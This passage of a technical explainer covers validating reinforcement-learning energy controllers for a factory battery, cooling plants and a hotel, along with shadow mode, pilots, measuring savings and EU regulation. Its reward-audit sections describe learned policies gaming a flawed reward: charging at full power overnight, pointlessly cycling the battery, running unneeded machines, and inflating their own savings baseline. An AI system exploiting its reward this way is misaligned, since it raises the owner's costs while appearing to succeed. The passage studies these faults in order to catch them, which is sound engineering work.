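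| 3. Replay recorded data | The saving persists with real loads and prices, and the plant model responds to each command in the right direction | Reject the model if any response has the wrong sign |
| 4. Run in shadow mode | For a full billing month, no command reaches the equipment and engineers can explain every large disagreement with the rules | Stop at the first command that reaches the equipment, or if a sensor needed for the comparison fails |
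| 5. Pilot | The return to the old rules works in a deliberate test, and the policy then stays within its limits | Return control at the first crossed limit, and end the pilot if the same cause recurs |
| 6. Measure savings | The 95% confidence interval for the saving lies above zero on the planned end date | Otherwise keep the old rules, and don't extend the test until the result looks good |

A new tariff or a change to the reward sends the policy back to the first stage.

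### The reward audit

The audit doesn't need a trained policy. The engineer takes a sound policy, adds one fault at a time, and calculates the reward and the physical measurements with and without the fault. One test day is not enough, so the next table uses cases from several days. On the factory's original four-hour day, buying cheap power lowers peak grid draw from 60 to 30 kW, but on a night with a steady 60 kW load, charging at full power raises it to 110 kW.

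| Fault | Measurement | Idle battery | Existing rules | Policy with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops load in the evening | Unserved energy (kWh) | 0 | 0 | 71.4 |
| Charges at full power overnight | Peak import (kW) | 60 | 60 | 110 |
| Drains the battery before an expensive morning | Final state of charge (kWh) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycles the battery through a night of flat prices | Battery throughput per kWh served (kWh) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
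| Runs unneeded machines on surplus solar power | Unneeded load (kWh) | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Runs a generator every other quarter-hour for two hours | Starts per day | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Forces a handover at the start of the evening | Time under fallback | 0% | – | 50% |

Matching the existing controller doesn't prove that a learned policy is sound, because that controller also drains the battery before an expensive morning by using it to cover any shortfall. Emptying the battery can still be the right choice, so the engineer should put a value on the missing energy and add it to the bill.

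High throughput isn't always a fault. On the four-hour day, the best policy puts 0.9 kWh through the battery for every kWh served, more than the pointless cycling does. The best policy saves 11 cents per kWh of throughput compared with an idle battery, while the pointless cycling adds €3.80 to the bill.

The earlier four-term reward, which counts the bill, curtailment, battery output and unserved demand, fails this audit. Dropping load scores about €50 worse than following the existing rules, as it should. But over 30 days, charging at full power overnight scores €531 better than leaving the battery idle, even though the demand charge leaves the factory €23 worse off.

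Cycling the battery at a flat price of €0.10 lowers the reward by €0.56, so the reward function narrowly passes this check. On the bright day with a full battery, cycling raises the reward by €1.27, and using that day's 120 kWh of surplus to run unneeded machines raises it by €6.00. Adding the demand charge and a small wear charge, and removing the curtailment and utilisation terms, would eliminate both gains.

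The monthly bill reveals a controller that inflates its own savings baseline, because the bill is €72.90 higher than under the existing rules. None of the seven measurements reveals this fault. To look for faults that nobody has thought of, the engineer can use an ordinary optimiser to calculate the best schedule under the written reward for each test day, then take the same measurements on that schedule.

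### What simulation and replay can show

The simulated test should cover whole weeks and seasons that were not used to train the policy or to choose between policies. Even then, a large saving in simulation may not occur on real equipment. The controller in the two-month cooling trial mentioned earlier saved no energy, although in simulation it had used 15–50% less than three sets of rules (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, 2024).

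Manjavacas and colleagues tried different learning methods and settings on a generic simulated building before they modelled the house they meant to control. Engineers at a factory could likewise save the model of the real plant for the final test, because repeatedly choosing methods and settings based on the same test period makes the results look better than they are.

Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies give similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend quick, simple tests first, then more realistic ones away from production, such as hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real control hardware to a simulated plant. These tests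 can expose delays and wrong units that would not appear if the controller were also simulated.

Replay works well for a battery. The factory's load, sunshine and prices don't depend on what the battery does, so an engineer can combine the recorded values with a battery model and calculate what a different policy would have cost. Replay works less well for a building because its recorded temperatures depend on the old controller's commands, and the records don't show what would have happened if a valve had been half open instead of shut.

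*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how Google and DeepMind applied reinforcement learning to the cooling plant at two commercial sites. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of data from a controller with fixed rules, many of whose settings had never changed. The neural network that predicted energy use learned to rely on weather and cooling demand and to ignore the commands. Its average error still looked good, but a policy that relied on it would have had almost no basis for choosing one command over another.

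The team therefore wrote tests that take a recorded moment, change one command, and compare the network's predicted effect with what engineers expect. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy at low demand and less at high demand. The team combined the results of a few dozen such tests into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

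To improve that score, they reduced the network's inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and sometimes accepted a larger average error. The network still missed the effect of some pumps. They fixed this by training only on data recorded under the learned controller, although there was about ten times as much data from the old one. Replay alone could not have supplied the data they used, because the learned controller first had to run the plant.

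### A hotel controller that has not yet moved a valve

The hotel study by Ali and colleagues, published in November 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of replay and shadow mode. Every five minutes, the controller chooses how far to open the chilled-water valve on each air-conditioning unit. It uses a variant of soft actor-critic, and its reward is

$$r_t = w_c C_t + w_e E_t - c_s\,\frac{|a_t-a_{t-1}|}{\Delta_{\max}} - w_v\,\frac{a_t}{100}$$

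Here $a_t$ is the valve opening in percent. The comfort term $C_t$ is zero within half a degree of the target temperature and falls to −1 at two degrees away. The energy term $E_t$ is $-\alpha$ times any consumption above a target. The last two terms penalise moving the valve and keeping it open.

The full formula also allows a bonus of $\beta$ for each unit of consumption below the target. The team set $\beta$ to zero because the bonus would reward keeping the valve shut. In the deployed version, comfort has a weight of 0.4 and energy 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 1.5 for most units. Fan-coil units, which usually serve single rooms, have no energy term.

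A zero bonus leaves some incentive to shut the valve. The comfort term can't fall below −1, so discomfort lowers the reward by at most 0.4 per step, while each unit of energy above the target lowers it by 0.9 (0.6 × 1.5). Shutting the valve therefore raises the reward if it avoids more than about 0.44 units of excess consumption. Once the comfort term reaches −1, the reward also stops changing as the room gets hotter. In one set of simulated runs for a second hotel, between 11% and 51% of steps were more than two degrees off target, where training had no signal to bring the temperature back.

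The first version of the controller trained in a simulator built from the hotel's records. The simulator predicted a command's effect by looking up the seven most similar past moments. But the existing controller opens valves when rooms are hot, so the records link open valves with hot rooms. The simulator can therefore treat open valves as the cause of the heat.

The simulator also got the relationship between valve opening and energy use wrong. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valves opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained in this simulator could have learned to open the valves wide to save energy. Forcing simulated energy use to rise with valve opening fixed this and cut the error in energy use over six hours to about a sixth of its previous value.

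The team abandoned the simulator. The team's second version learns each night from the hotel's recorded commands and their results, with a penalty for moving far from the policy in use. In a 60-day replay, an early form without the later corrections drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's valve positions. Before a four-week test of the current form, the team set its criteria, including a median distance of at most five points from the policy in use. It has not published interim results.

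Commands from either version must pass several fixed limits before they reach the valves, and training can't weaken these limits. A command can change by at most 10 percentage points per step, so a full opening takes 50 minutes. The software also holds a position for three steps, ignores changes below 2%, and writes commands only to units that an operator has registered as live.

Another rule returns a unit to the old controller when its measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60%. This threshold is loose because a room could be uncomfortable more than half the time without triggering it. A limit based on the old controller's violation rate in similar weather would be more useful.

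The first version has run in shadow mode on 104 units since 19 September 2026, and none of its commands has reached the equipment. It tends to open valves further in warmer rooms, as it should, but it jumps between extreme valve positions on the fan-coil units, which it had not trained on. The fans on those units were off in 23% of steps, although the exported data had shown them always on. The energy meter is awaiting repair, so the team can't yet estimate any saving. The team found all three problems in shadow mode without risk to guests, and each would stop the controller at stage 4 of the procedure above.

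Ali and colleagues separate five levels of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Paired comparison in a simulator | How the policy performs in that simulator |
| Scores on recorded days held back from training | How the policy relates to past data |
| Shadow mode | Whether its live commands are sensible |
| Active pilot | What happens to comfort and energy use |
| Certified measurement | How much energy it saves |

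The hotel controller has reached the third level. Its reported 10% reduction in energy use and its drop in comfort violations from 57% to 42% come from a single unit in the simulator. Nobody has yet shown a real saving from the learned controller, as the team states, but the team still concludes that the 60-day replay shows the controller is fit to take control. That is hard to accept while the current version has no published results and the older version jumps between extremes in shadow mode.

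### Adding up commands that nobody executed

Shadow mode is also less informative when the plant includes storage. The old controller determines how full the battery is, so the test doesn't show how the policy would perform at the charge levels its own earlier decisions would have produced.

In the example factory, the best policy would charge the battery at 50 kW in both of the first two hours. The existing rules store only the solar surplus, so the real battery can deliver 48.6 kWh that evening instead of 81 kWh. If an engineer adds up the cost of the policy's logged commands, the policy seems to cost €4.00 for cheap power plus €21.42 in the evening, or €25.42 in total. That is more than the €21.42 under the rules, although the policy would cost only €15.70 if it were in control.

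The remedy is to simulate a second battery alongside the real one. The policy observes the simulated battery's charge, which the software updates according to the policy's commands. Load, sunshine and prices still come from live data. For a hot-water tank or a building, the simulated store needs a thermal model, so the test is again subject to simulator errors.

### Controllers that have run real plant

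The Google and DeepMind controller controlled equipment at two sites, a university cooling plant and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its reward was the negative of the energy used, and comfort and safety were separate constraints. There were 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. The controller discarded any command that would break a limit immediately or was likely to break one later, then usually chose the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use.

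Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rules for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and it stayed within its limits about as often as the rules did. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, which makes the comparison stricter.

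The trials took place between the cold and hot seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so they might be lower over a full year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count the better-known cooling of Google's own data centres as reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source confirming it.

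Running the controller also exposed errors in the limits. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted command. At other times, the old rules took actions that the learned controller was not allowed to take, and the engineers found that the limits were too strict. Logging such cases is also useful in shadow mode, before a missing command can affect the building.

Moshari and colleagues, at Lund University in Sweden, had their controller learn while it ran the district heating of several neighbouring buildings for a full heating season, without simulation or prior training. The buildings used 7.9% less heat than in the previous year, which was warmer, and 29.7% less than a baseline from several earlier years. The water also returned to the network 3.85°C cooler, a sign that the buildings extracted more heat from it. The occupants remained comfortable.

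This is much longer than the three-day Darmstadt trial, in which the learned policy did worse than the rules. But the two savings figures differ almost fourfold. The team adjusted for temperature in several ways, but comparing separate years still can't rule out the effects of other changes, such as repairs or different occupancy. Daily alternation, as at the two cooling sites, would have given stronger evidence.

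Alternating between the learned policy and the rules requires two corrections in a plant with a battery. Energy left in the battery at a handover lowers the next controller's costs. If the learned policy leaves 50 kWh, using it the next evening under the rules can save €13.50. Dropping two hours of data does not remove this effect, so the engineer also has to value the stored energy at each handover.

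The demand charge is harder to divide between controllers because a single day's peak can set it for the whole month. Suppose the learned policy charges the battery at full power overnight on 15 days and the battery stays idle on the others. This saves €238 in energy costs, but the higher peak adds €500 to the bill. The pilot therefore has to record each controller's peak separately or run each controller for whole months.

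The pilot also needs defined conditions that trigger a return to the old rules. For the factory, these could be the controller disconnecting any load, a draw above 60 kW, a missing battery reading, or too little stored energy to keep essential machines running until a backup generator starts. Before the pilot begins, someone should unplug the computer that runs the policy and check that the old rules take over.

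### How long it takes to confirm a saving

A building can't run under two controllers at the same time, so every saving is a comparison with an estimate. Ali and colleagues subtract each day's metered use from the prediction of their baseline model of the old controller. They calculate the necessary test length with a formula from Guideline 14 of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Leaving out a factor close to 1, it is

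$$u = \frac{1.26\,t\,\text{CV}}{F}\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,m}}$$

In this formula, $u$ is the uncertainty as a share of the saving, $F$ is the saving as a share of energy use, and $m$ is the number of test days. CV is the model's typical daily error as a share of average use, here 8.6%. The symbol $\rho$ is the correlation between one day's error and the next day's, here 0.7, and $t$ depends on the confidence level.

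Measuring a 10% saving to within half its value, at 68% confidence, takes about 27 days. Ali and colleagues round this to four weeks, and give about four months for a 5% saving. Halving the saving quadruples the time because $m$ is under a square root.

These are modest standards of proof. After four weeks, a true 10% saving would typically be reported as "between 5% and 15%", with about one chance in three that the true saving lies outside that range. At 95% confidence, the four-week range is roughly 0 to 20%, and narrowing it to between 5% and 15% would take over three months.

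The formula also assumes that the baseline is right on average. The model predicted one 46-day period to within 0.07%, but it was off by almost 8% over an earlier 43-day period because the hotel had begun to use more energy in similar weather. An error of that size would obscure a 5% saving, however long the test lasted. Retraining on a longer history cut the total error on one test period from 6% to 1.4%. The baseline comes from the second hotel, but the shadow test runs in the first, so the four-week estimate may not hold there.

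Many published field trials would not meet even this standard. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers covering 206 tests in homes and commercial buildings. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable savings estimates. In the remaining papers, average cost savings, weighted toward longer tests, were 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These averages mostly reflect model predictive control, because only 16 of the 104 papers tested reinforcement learning.

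The review recommends comparing a controller with measurements from the same building, over at least a week and ideally a month or more. It also recommends controlling the whole building or accounting for heat that flows between rooms. Otherwise, a controller for one office can appear to save energy when cooler air from next door is helping to cool that office.

Only 13 of the papers report the costs of installing and running the controller or discuss related difficulties, though these can decide whether a project is worthwhile. In the example factory, the best policy saves €3.91 a day over the existing rules after battery wear, or about €1,430 a year if every day is alike. If the simulator, tests and pilot together cost €10,000, the factory would need about seven years to recover the money. A simple change to the existing rules, such as charging the battery whenever power costs €0.10, might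 achieve most of that saving.

Someone other than the person whose controller is being tested should measure the saving. The baseline, end date and method should be fixed in advance, and the figures should come from the utility's meter. The result should account for demand charges, fuel, battery wear and lost production, whether or not the reward included them.

### What law and standards require

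In the European Union, the legal duties depend mainly on whether the controller is a safety component. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers of such systems must meet requirements including risk management, documentation and human oversight.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A safety component now either is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. AI used solely for performance optimisation or automation unrelated to safety is exempt unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

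A policy that only decides when the factory's battery charges looks like performance optimisation, provided independent protection stops the battery from overheating. If the policy's own commands were the only safeguard, a failure could endanger people, and the exemption would no longer apply. The limits placed between the policy and the equipment may therefore affect the policy's legal status as well as its safety.

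In its electricity grid examples, the *Critical Infrastructure* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. A demand forecast used to optimise the grid is not high-risk if separate systems handle safety. A system that only warns a grid control room of a possible outage is also not high-risk, because the operators decide what to do and have other safeguards.

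One example close to dispatch is forecasting grid imbalance for each 15-minute interval. Wrong forecasts can lead to poor dispatch and even affect stability, but the draft guidelines do not class this forecasting as high-risk because its link to any harm is indirect. None of the examples is a learned controller that dispatches energy by itself. The European Commission describes the draft guidelines as not exhaustive and open to updates.

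As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the amendment postponed the high-risk duties for energy supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI that is part of a regulated product now start on 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery rules by that same date. A high-risk system already in service when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

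Functional-safety standards are older than these laws and apply to the protective equipment itself. IEC 61508, the general international standard, grades safety functions by how often they may fail. For a function in continuous use, even the lowest grade requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A month in shadow mode without a fault is only 720 hours, too short to show that a learned policy meets that limit. A simple temperature switch with a known failure rate is much easier to certify, which is a good reason to leave protection to conventional equipment.

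The guidance from CISA and its partners is non-binding advice for operators of critical infrastructure. It warns that AI may not meet the safety standards these sites require, and that most international AI standards were written with office computing in mind. People remain responsible for functional safety, and the guidance advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional control, log the AI's inputs and commands, and add possible AI failures to their existing safety procedures.

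The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can grow before anyone notices. A controller that acts every three minutes issues 480 commands a day, too many for a person to sensibly approve one by one. The agencies suggest adding points for human intervention at safety thresholds or changes of state. In the factory, an operator could approve each new version of the policy, every change to its limits and every return to learned control after a fallback. The agencies also warn that operators can lose the skills they would need when the AI fails, so operators need to practice running the plant without it.
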